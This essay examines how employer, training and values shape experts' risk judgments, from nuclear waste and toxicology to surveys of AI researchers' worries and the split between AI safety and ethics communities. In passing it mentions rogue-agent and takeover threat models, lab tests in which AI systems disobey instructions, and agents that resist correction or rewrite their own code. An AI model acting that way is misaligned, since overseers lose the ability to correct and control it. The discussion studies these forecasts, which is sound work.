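The surgeons and protection officers shared an employer, so that cannot explain their disagreement. Their work could, because surgeons see the patients whom X-rays help, while protection officers see the staff's dose records. Their different training could also explain it. Selection is another possibility, since some people may become protection officers because they like rules. A case study cannot separate these explanations or estimate how much of the disagreement each accounts for.

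In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) used a survey from around 1990 to compare the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. All were members of a large American scientific association and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, two states with extensive federal nuclear facilities. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories.

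These differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.07 is significant, and it explains only about half a percent of the variance.

The gap between state and federal scientists is hard to explain with cultural theory. Both groups work in bureaucracies with ranks and rules, so grid and group should predict similar fears. Their employers' material interests fit the gap better, because the federal government had produced much of the waste and needed somewhere to put it, while the states might have to take it. Selection also fits better, since a biologist who considers nuclear waste a grave danger is unlikely to apply to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

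Differences in knowledge might also explain some of the pattern. Life scientists study what radiation does to living tissue, and engineers study how well a container holds it, so each may know more about a different part of the problem. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, tried to measure knowledge directly by asking the same scientists, and four other groups, whether they agreed with three statements about radiation, such as that man-made radiation had produced new species. Scientists averaged 2.27 correct answers out of three, compared with 0.87 for the general public. In every group, people with higher scores saw less risk in nuclear waste.

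That link comes partly from the questions themselves. Each of the three wrong answers makes man-made radiation seem more dangerous than it is, so the test can identify people who overestimate the danger but not those who underestimate it. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid for the study, and one of its scientists helped write the questions.

Even so, the scores suggest that knowledge does not fully explain differences in perceived risk. Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, averaged 1.35 correct answers, nearly the same as the 1.46 averaged by members of business associations. Yet 71% of the Sierra Club members saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting nuclear waste, compared with 37% of the business members.

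### From a scientific belief to a safety rule

Scientists who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) separated beliefs about the evidence from views on policy by asking about very small doses of radiation, whose effect on cancer was still uncertain. The study surveyed 872 staff at four national laboratories and 865 members of an activist network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate.

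Respondents said which of three models of how harm varies with dose was most likely to be correct, and which one regulators should assume when they set safety standards. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. In the supralinear model, small doses are disproportionately harmful.

The threshold model was the most popular answer to the scientific question in both groups, but 70.2% of the laboratory staff chose it, compared with 47.7% of the Union's members. This gap is almost certainly due in part to selection, since people join a campaigning organisation because they agree with it, as Barke and colleagues acknowledge. The groups also had different training. Nearly half of the laboratory sample were engineers, while 29% of the Union's members were life scientists.

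The two groups were more alike in whether they wanted regulators to be more cautious than their own scientific views implied. About half of each (53.1% of the laboratory staff and 50.2% of the Union's members) wanted regulators to assume a model that implied more danger than the one they themselves thought most likely, and fewer than 1% wanted one that implied less. Scientists with egalitarian values were more likely than others to want standards based on the supralinear model, while those who preferred to leave technical decisions to experts were less likely to add any margin of caution. How liberal or conservative the scientists were made no detectable difference once the statistical model included these other values.

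As in the Norwich survey, values were related to how much risk people would accept. But the laboratory staff and the Union's members also disagreed about the science, so differences over caution cannot fully explain their disagreement.

### Chemicals

Toxicologists often have to judge from animal experiments whether a chemical will harm people. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of a 1992 article, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists employed by industry considered chemicals more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did, a difference the paper calls "affiliation bias".

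The clearest example is how toxicologists responded to the claim that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% in universities and 52.7% in government.

In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated the question in Canada, where 150 of the 490 members of the national toxicology society replied. They also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is generally a reliable guide to a human's. The table shows the share of toxicologists and of the Canadian public who agreed with each statement.

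| Group in Canada | Animal reactions reliably predict human ones | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists in industry | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Toxicologists in universities | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Toxicologists in government | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| General public | 60.3% | 82.3% |

The three groups of toxicologists had about the same confidence in animal tests in general. When the tests found cancer, confidence fell by 26 points among industrial toxicologists and by 12 or 13 points in the other two groups. The larger drop in industry looks like material interest, because such a result could harm a company that sells chemicals. Greater knowledge of the tests' weaknesses is a less likely explanation, because it should have made industrial toxicologists less confident in animal tests in general.

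There is an innocent explanation, however. A test might catch 95 of every 100 chemicals that cause cancer but also raise a false alarm for 30 of every 100 harmless ones. If one chemical in ten causes cancer, such a test would raise 95 true alarms and 270 false ones among 1,000 chemicals. Only 26% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 99% of its all-clears. A toxicologist who had seen many such results could reasonably trust the test in general and distrust its alarms. The toxicologists in industry did more product testing and worked more with humans than the others, so they may have seen more alarms turn out to be false.

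The Canadian groups were also small, with 37 to 60 people each. If employer made no difference, a gap at least as large as the 16-point gap found between industry and universities would still appear about one time in nine. The result is more convincing because the American survey had already found a larger gap in the same direction. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the effect of employer is reliable but that they cannot tell what causes it.

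The Canadian survey also included a few worldview statements. Toxicologists who agreed that treating people more equally would reduce the country's problems tended to rate 38 assorted hazards as riskier. The correlation was 0.20, the same as the average for egalitarianism in the meta-analysis that Lord cites, though the match may be a coincidence because a single statement is a crude measure of worldview. The toxicologists rated most hazards as much less risky than the public did, but their training had not obviously weakened the link between values and perceived risk.

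In a part of the survey closer to their daily work, the toxicologists received a table of results from four cancer studies on rats and mice, for a real chemical identified only as "Chemical B", and graded the evidence using the official criteria of the American government's testing programme. Only eight gave the same grade as the majority of the programme's own panel on all four studies. Women were more likely than men to see signs of cancer, as were people who feared nuclear power plants, a risk unrelated to the studies.

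But those who believed that people in authority abuse their power were less likely to see signs of cancer in these studies, even though they rated hazards in general as riskier. A cultural theorist would have expected people who distrust authority to see more danger in both cases.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. For a study published in 2007, Maria Powell interviewed scientists at a large American research university who either developed these materials or might later study their effects on health and the environment. Most of the developers saw no new or substantial risk, while most of the others worried about unforeseen and possibly serious effects.

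Much of the disagreement was about whether the materials were new. Developers could point to carbon black, a nanoparticle that manufacturers used in crayons and tyres long before anyone talked about nanotechnology. Researchers who study health effects could reply that an unfamiliar particle may behave differently in the lungs, however old its chemistry is.

The type of employer cannot explain the split, because everyone worked at the same university. Differences in what they knew explain it better. Mody (2008) reports in *The larger world of nano* that nearly all the nanoscientists Powell interviewed, mostly physicists and chemists, had learned about the toxicity of nanomaterials from the mass media, and only one had read peer-reviewed articles on it. Yet they were certain that the public's fears were irrational. Their confidence resembles the "certainty trough", a pattern in which people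 who rely on a body of knowledge without producing it are surest of it.

So the developers were experts on nanomaterials but not on their toxicity. The evidence on toxicity was still ambiguous, as Mody points out, so the more worried scientists were not necessarily right. Self-interest may also have influenced both groups, since developers stood to lose from regulation and scientists who study health effects stood to gain research money from public concern. Selection may matter too, because people who worry about what new substances do to the body have a reason to go into toxicology.

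A 2007 survey compared 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists with 1,015 members of the public. Of these studies, it comes closest to comparing threat models, because it asked about several kinds of harm. Mody gives the share of each group who expected nanotechnology to cause each kind.

| Expected harm | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 30% | 20% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
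| An arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of American jobs | 6% | 38% |

The scientists were more worried than the public about health and less worried about everything else. Simple self-interest would not predict this, since health hazards are a good reason to regulate scientists' own laboratories. Mody suggests that natural scientists focus on risks that natural science can investigate. If he is right, machine learning researchers might notice an AI system that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal sooner than one that puts people out of work. The nanotechnology scientists may also have had good reasons to think jobs were safe, or they may have given little thought to unemployment because their own skills were in demand.

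### Judges who agree about the law

In all these cases, scientists had to judge something that the evidence did not settle. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Professional training might therefore protect people better from this influence on questions well within their expertise.

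Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, tested this with 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone completed a short version of Kahan's worldview scales and then decided whether someone in an invented case had broken a law. The researchers varied details that should not affect the legal answer but might provoke people with particular values.

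In one case, Kahan and colleagues asked members of the public whether an officer had broken the law by passing information to a family counselling centre. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed them in the other. When it supported them, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation, despite their opposing worldviews. When it opposed them, the two groups diverged, and the share of egalitarian individualists who found a violation rose to 60%.

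Worldview did not noticeably affect the judges' or lawyers' answers, but it affected the law students' answers only a little less than the public's. This suggests that experience reduces the effect of worldview more than a talent for law does. However, the study did not follow students through their careers, so part of the difference may arise because some people whose values influence how they read the law leave the profession.

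The judges resisted identity-protective cognition only in legal reasoning. When asked about the risks of climate change or of legalising marijuana, they divided by worldview just as the public did.

Judges who shared a mistaken habit would all give the same wrong answer, and the experiment would count their agreement as resistance to bias. The cases were also invented, so the judges had less at stake than they would in a real courtroom.

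### Rules, feedback and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Kahan and colleagues attribute the judges' resistance to pattern recognition. An experienced chess player who has played through thousands of positions can see at a glance which are strong. Judges likewise learn to recognise types of case and to notice the facts that matter in each. Experts sharpen this skill by reviewing their successes and failures.

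If this explanation is right, the protection probably depends on the profession having settled rules, so that its members agree on what counts as a good answer, and on members finding out fairly soon when they are wrong. Judges, for example, have statutes and precedents, and higher courts can overturn their decisions.

Toxicologists had official criteria for grading the studies of Chemical B and still disagreed, so written rules are evidently not enough. They also get little feedback, since a toxicologist who declares a chemical safe may never learn whether it gave somebody cancer thirty years later. The effect of a very small dose of radiation is just as hard to detect among cancers with other causes. This lack of feedback could explain why scientists' judgments in these fields were related to their employers and values. However, none of the studies tested this explanation, and judges and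 toxicologists differ in many other ways.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition well. No accepted method converts a laboratory test in which an AI system disobeys its instructions into a probability that such systems will escape human control. Forecasters have also had no series of AI catastrophes from which to learn which warning signs are reliable. AI researchers do get quick feedback when they train a system and measure what it can do, and they may judge such questions very well. But expertise did not help the judges agree about the climate, and skill at building AI systems may not carry over to predicting their effects on the world.

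The three threat models also differ in how much feedback forecasters get. A bank that expects criminals to use AI for fraud can compare its forecast with its losses every month. Somebody who expects terrorists to use AI to start a pandemic, or a rogue AI system to seize power, can't make that kind of comparison. Structural harms may build up over years, and observers can disagree about their cause even afterwards, as they did about the Uber crash. If feedback protects experts, social position should influence forecasts of everyday fraud less than forecasts of a pandemic, an AI takeover or a slow concentration of power.

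## A survey of 4,260 AI researchers and their worries

Scientists' views on nuclear waste and chemicals differed by employer. A University College London (UCL) survey, which its organisers believe is the largest yet of AI researchers, can help show whether the same is true for AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 4,260 people by gender and type of employer. The study did not measure worldview, so its results bear on the original version of cultural theory, in which social position shapes fear.

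### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues recruited participants through arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from January 2020 to February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024.

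The survey's response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started it. Of those 7,595 people, 5,318 finished, and the final analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Such a low rate could skew the results if people with particular worries were more willing to answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume this happened to some extent.

Of the final sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Men made up 81% and women 18%. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, though the survey was only in English. "Industry" is a crude category because it groups a leading AI company with a bank that employs a few data scientists. The answers are also more than two years old, and researchers' fears may have changed since.

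### Sorting the worries

The most useful question for comparing threat models was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 written answers. Topic-finding software gave poor results, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. They report no measure of how often two people would have chosen the same category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

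O'Donovan and colleagues did not use the three threat models. The table shows one way to sort their codes into those models, with the share of answers that received each code.

| Threat model | Codes that fit fairly well | Codes that fit on some readings |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use 10.6%, manipulation 1.9%, fraud 0.9% | Misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% |
| Structural | Jobs 7.1%, power concentration 3.9%, inequality 3.8%, profit-driven development 3.2% | General societal impacts 5.2%, tech companies 2.1%, disempowerment 1.0% |
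| Rogue agent | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% | Advanced AI 2.0%, safety 1.6% |

The codes in the middle column add up to 13.4% for misuse, 18.0% for structural harm and 7.4% for rogue agents. With the doubtful codes included, the totals are 32.1%, 26.3% and 11.0%. These are upper limits, because one answer can have several codes. Rogue agents come last either way, but structural harm comes first without the doubtful codes and misuse comes first with them.

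The largest of these codes is "misuse", officially described as "incorrect or inappropriate use". That covers a doctor who trusts a faulty diagnosis as well as a criminal, but the example O'Donovan and colleagues give is of a powerful tool in "the wrong hands". Karanam found that few people who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it was often unclear whom they had in mind or whether they meant deliberate harm. Misinformation is also ambiguous, since a propagandist can spread it on purpose and a chatbot can produce it by mistake.

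Even the codes that seem to fit contain mixed answers. One respondent, whose answer the team coded as malicious use, worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" and added that rogue superintelligence was not the problem. The worry about corporations belongs at least partly to the structural model. "Alignment and control" includes a worry about people making important decisions with AI that may not share their interests, which could mean a system with goals of its own or an unreliable one. "Existential risk" covers any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, so it could also include answers from people who feared an engineered pandemic.

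Many other answers fit none of the three models. Bias (4.5%) and poor performance (4.0%) are closer to accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense of the word. Hype (5.1%) came up more often than existential risk, and 1.0% worried that progress in AI might stall.

### A top worry is not a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. They take this as a corrective to the AI safety community's attention to long-term dangers, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

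Answers to this question don't justify so strong a conclusion. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of mass unemployment at 60% and of human extinction at 5%. She might well write "jobs" because she expects mass unemployment to happen. A colleague who puts extinction at 1% might write "extinction" because nothing else would be as bad. The survey would count only the colleague as worried about existential risk, although the first researcher thinks extinction is five times as likely as the colleague does. People's answers also depend on how soon they expect a danger and on what they have just been reading about.

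In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

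This 5% is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 3.4% of people in the UCL survey who named existential risk. Both figures could be accurate for the same researchers.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Of the respondents, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% said so of worsening inequality. Most respondents therefore took both misuse and structural harm seriously, which a question about their top worry alone would not have shown. Grace and colleagues point out that these ratings mix likelihood with severity.

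Probability estimates have problems too. A separate group in the same survey estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such a catastrophe. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause one, so this probability should be no higher than the general one. But the median was 10%, twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates this unstable cannot measure precisely how worried a group is, but they are still useful for comparing groups that answered the same question.

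Several AI researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, observed that the six venues did not include the leading conferences on AI and ethics, whose contributors might have had different priorities.

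The two survey teams have social positions too. Grace works at AI Impacts, which has received money from funders concerned about existential risk. The UCL team belongs to a department that studies science and technology as social activities, and its project aimed to bring public voices into AI. Each team asked questions that made its own subject look important. A cultural theorist would expect this, but it could also happen because people study what interests them. Grace replied to her critics that her colleagues' views were more varied than people assumed and that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction.

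### Gender, employer and belief in AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether how often respondents named particular worries varied with their gender, their employer, and whether they believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the survey did not define the term. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed.

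The last column of the table gives the variance explained by group membership. These values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages and the make-up of the whole sample.

| Groups | Worry | Share naming it | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Bias | 8% and 4% | 0.5% |
| Firms and universities | Hype | 7% and 4% | 0.4% |
| Firms and universities | Jobs | 9% and 7% | 0.1% |
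| Firms and universities | Environment | 0% and 2% | 0.5% |
| AGI believers and disbelievers | Existential risk or alignment | 5% and 1% | 1.0% |
| AGI believers and disbelievers | Hype | 2% and 10% | 3.2% |
| AGI believers and disbelievers | Privacy | 5% and 2% | 0.5% |

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, but only 8% of women and 4% of men did so. Because women were 18% of the sample, the correlation between gender and naming bias is about 0.07, which corresponds to the 0.5% in the table. Gender therefore barely helps predict what a researcher fears most. The gap is easier to see among those who named bias, about 31% of whom would be women.

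O'Donovan and colleagues had expected such a difference. They drew on feminist sociology, which holds that marginalised people's social position helps them notice problems others miss. Women may have encountered biased systems more often, in which case their position gives them better information. They may also be more likely to choose research on fairness. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

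Material interest only partly explains the differences between researchers in firms and those in universities. Researchers in firms were less likely to name environmental damage, as one would expect if they preferred not to think about their employers' electricity use. Yet they were more likely to worry about hype and job losses, even though hype can help a firm raise money and some firms may sell products that replace workers. They may worry more about these problems because they see more of them.

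The largest gaps were between people who disagreed about AGI, a difference of belief rather than social position. Some of this is nearly circular, since someone who thinks AGI may never arrive has little reason to fear losing control of it and good reason to complain about hype. It is less clear why people who expect AGI would worry more about privacy.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues counted a result as significant if a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the groups did not differ. With 51 codes and five variables (the other two were optimism about AI and the view that the public is ignorant of it), they could have run up to 255 tests. If they ran all of them, about thirteen would have come out significant by chance. They say they ran the tests selectively but don't say how many.

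A strict remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0002. Most of the gaps in the table meet this threshold. O'Donovan and colleagues report a probability of 0.00002 for the gaps between firms and universities on hype and the environment, and for the gap on privacy. The rounded figures imply about 0.00001 for gender and bias, and even less for AGI and existential risk. The gap on jobs does not meet the threshold, because its probability would be about 0.05 even if everyone outside the universities worked for a firm.

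The most important result for the rogue-agent model may be that researchers in academia and industry gave similar answers about existential risk. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named it as a concern, and Grace and colleagues found that both groups had a median extinction estimate of 5%. If working for a company made people play down the dangers of its technology, one would expect lower figures in industry.

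These comparisons could miss real differences. In the UCL survey, at most about 30 people in firms can have named existential risk, too few to detect a gap much smaller than one and a half percentage points. Medians can also hide differences, because many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and two groups with the same median can differ at the extremes. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, estimates did vary with other characteristics. The median estimate was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those from North America and Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking more about the question may lead people to see more danger, but people who already fear AI may also think about it more.

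### Values among AI scientists

Another survey bears on whether values matter more than profession. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) analysed answers given in March and April 2022 by 2,199 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a version of the study in 2025.

The scientists rated how likely AI was to have various effects. Bao combined four harmful ones into a single score for perceived risk: worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses from automation. All four fit the structural threat model better than the other two models, so the study comes closer than most to measuring belief in a specific threat model.

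Politically liberal scientists saw more risk and less benefit than conservative ones. Scientists who agreed that "scientists know best what is good for the public" saw less risk. A cultural theorist would predict roughly this if liberals tend to be egalitarian and people who defer to experts tend to be hierarchical, but Bao measured political ideology and attitudes to science, not the worldviews of cultural theory. The political difference is unlike the one O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found among the American public in 2021, when more conservative people were less keen on AI in general.

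Bao added groups of predictors one at a time to a statistical model of perceived risk. Values added 4.6 percentage points to the variance explained, attention to political and science news added 3.5, and field of research and cross-field collaboration together added 0.7. The full model explained 10.2% of the variance.

Entering values into the model before profession favours values. If liberal scientists tend to work in certain fields, any variation that values and field both explain is counted under values. Bao's professional factors also left out employer, which mattered in the studies of toxicologists and nuclear scientists. So the small figure for profession does not show that social position is unimportant.

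Still, nearly 90% of the differences in perceived risk remained unexplained. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and their political views were close to the sample average. The 21% who saw high risks and few benefits were the most liberal. Values may be more useful for identifying people with one-sided views than for predicting what the typical AI scientist thinks.

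### The certainty trough

Social position might also affect how sure people are of their beliefs, as the nanotechnology developers' confidence suggested. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, described the full pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). He arranged people by how far they are from producing technical knowledge. Those who produce it are quite uncertain, because they know how tests can mislead. Those who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge, but don't produce it, are much more confident. Outsiders, especially those who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology, are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the confident users are at the bottom of a trough.

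Engineers who test a missile's guidance might doubt its official accuracy figure, while officers who plan to use the missile might trust the figure and supporters of bomber aircraft might dismiss it. For AI, one would look for the trough among investors, executives and officials who rely on researchers' results. They could be confident that AI is safe or that it will bring disaster, since the theory concerns how certain they are, not how afraid.

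O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support a related idea, "distance lends enchantment", because there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. Their data do not establish that uncertainty. The survey found many different worries, but people can disagree without any of them being unsure.

The pattern changes when the researchers are compared with the British public, who are further from AI research but less positive about AI. In a 2023 poll, 36% of the public thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of the researchers thought so. The public was also less certain about what AI companies should be allowed to use as training data, with 25% answering "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Yet the two groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent,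 and cybercrime. Nanotechnology scientists and the public had differed much more over which harms to expect.

The public's uncertainty is compatible with MacKenzie's trough, which predicts that people far from a technology will be uncertain about it. The theory predicts the same of people close to the technology, and the survey by Grace and colleagues offers some support for this, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-term outcomes. But neither survey covered the people in between, who should be the most confident according to the theory.

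The researchers in firms are a poor substitute for that middle group because they had all written research papers on AI or its uses, so they produce technical knowledge as well as using it. They were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI, but this is not good evidence of the confidence MacKenzie described.

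## The AI safety and AI ethics research communities

The UCL survey recorded the worries of individual researchers, but cultural theory is mainly about groups. Two research communities have formed around different worries about AI. The AI safety community focuses on controlling advanced systems, and its best-known writers fear rogue agents. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms, such as face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. If people pick up their threat models from those around them, members of each community should work mostly with one another.

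### How separate are they?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

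A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Authors got their labels the same way, based on all their papers combined. The co-author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of co-authorships joined two people from the same community. If the communities were equal in size and people ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, the figure would be about 50%. The real figure was also significantly higher than in 1,000 networks in which they shuffled the community labels, and higher than in others in which they rewired the ties but kept each person's number of co-authors.

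However, 51% of the same authors count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one side, but this description does not fit their definitions. A pure safety author cannot have co-written a paper with a pure ethics author, because that paper would be in both their records. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%, so the 16.9% of ties that cross the divide must involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to a side.

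The separate figures for the two communities support this reading. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 ties between the communities, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, are within a community. This matches the headline figure without a third group, so that figure includes people who lean one way but have published on both sides.

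The 51% figure may overstate the mixing, though. "Transparency" is on the ethics list, so a safety researcher with ten papers could be counted as mixed for using that word in one abstract.

The papers that connect two authors also help determine their labels, and shuffling the labels does not remove this problem. Two authors whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. It would also help to know the homophily of other neighbouring fields, since people who study a subject tend to write with others who study it.

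Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But the figure is 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the general importance of prolific authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the original top 1% fell to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

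Co-authorship distances show only a modest divide between the two communities. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five co-authorship steps of each other in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Ethics researchers are so loosely connected that only 15.0% of pairs among them are that close, which makes them slightly closer, by this measure, to safety researchers than to one another.

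The two fields can be separate without being hostile. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and 32 papers, less than 1%, as in "radical confrontation" with the other field. The confrontational share was 1.5% among ethics papers, about four times the share among safety papers.

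These ratings involve a good deal of judgment. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings. They also define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. That is too strong for many of the papers, since a paper on training a system with noisy data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss them.

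The quarrel is also a poor guide to what safety researchers study. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, sorted the risks into eight types. Noisy or unusual data was the most common, and undesirable behaviour was the least. Undesirable behaviour includes agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code, and is the closest of the eight to the rogue-agent model. The review tilts towards engineering because its search used terms such as "robust" and left out web forums, where much of the discussion of rogue agents takes place. Still, it shows that many people who publish on AI safety work on ordinary reliability.

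The labels also differ from the three threat models in other ways. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI misuse" and "AI arms race", and their ethics keywords include deepfakes and job automation, so both lists cover misuse and structural harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the plainest definition of AI safety: any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would include fairness research, but they argue that safety researchers tend to think of their field in ways that conflict with it.

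Training probably explains some of the separation. A machine learning researcher and a sociologist might rarely write papers together even if they agreed about every danger. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with a technical focus worked across disciplines less often and valued research on human subjects less. Most participants came from a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the gap may be wider elsewhere.

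### How the safety community formed

Co-authorship records cannot show how people came to hold their beliefs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study of the AI safety community's customs and institutions by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, comes closer. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the study, this community grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's time and money; longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of people in the distant future; and the study of risks to humanity's existence.

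Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how people join the AI safety community. She wants to understand the ethical consequences of AI, so she joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and follows debates on web forums. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads forum posts on safety in her spare time. Each step brings her into more contact with people who worry about these dangers.

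In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes the money and institutions behind the AI safety community. When her team began its research in 2022, the community was fairly small but had ample funding from philanthropies and technology billionaires. Students could go from campus groups to fellowships and boot camps and then to jobs at AI companies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed vacancies and advised people to choose problems that were important, solvable and neglected. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed seemed earnest to her, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

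Prizes also directed people's attention. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, estimated a 15% chance that, if somebody built AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its future potential. The fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and other prizes went as high as $1.5 million. Beckstead later added to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund would probably never pay the prizes, because Bankman-Fried's company had gone bankrupt.

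The Future Fund offered as large a prize for an analysis that lowered the estimate as for one that raised it, so it was not simply rewarding pessimism. Open Philanthropy, another large funder, held a similar contest in 2023 and asked for challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. But the Future Fund's questions were about when AGI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it, so someone who thought AI's main danger was to workers or democracy had little to submit. A funder can influence which threat models people study even if it is neutral about the answers.

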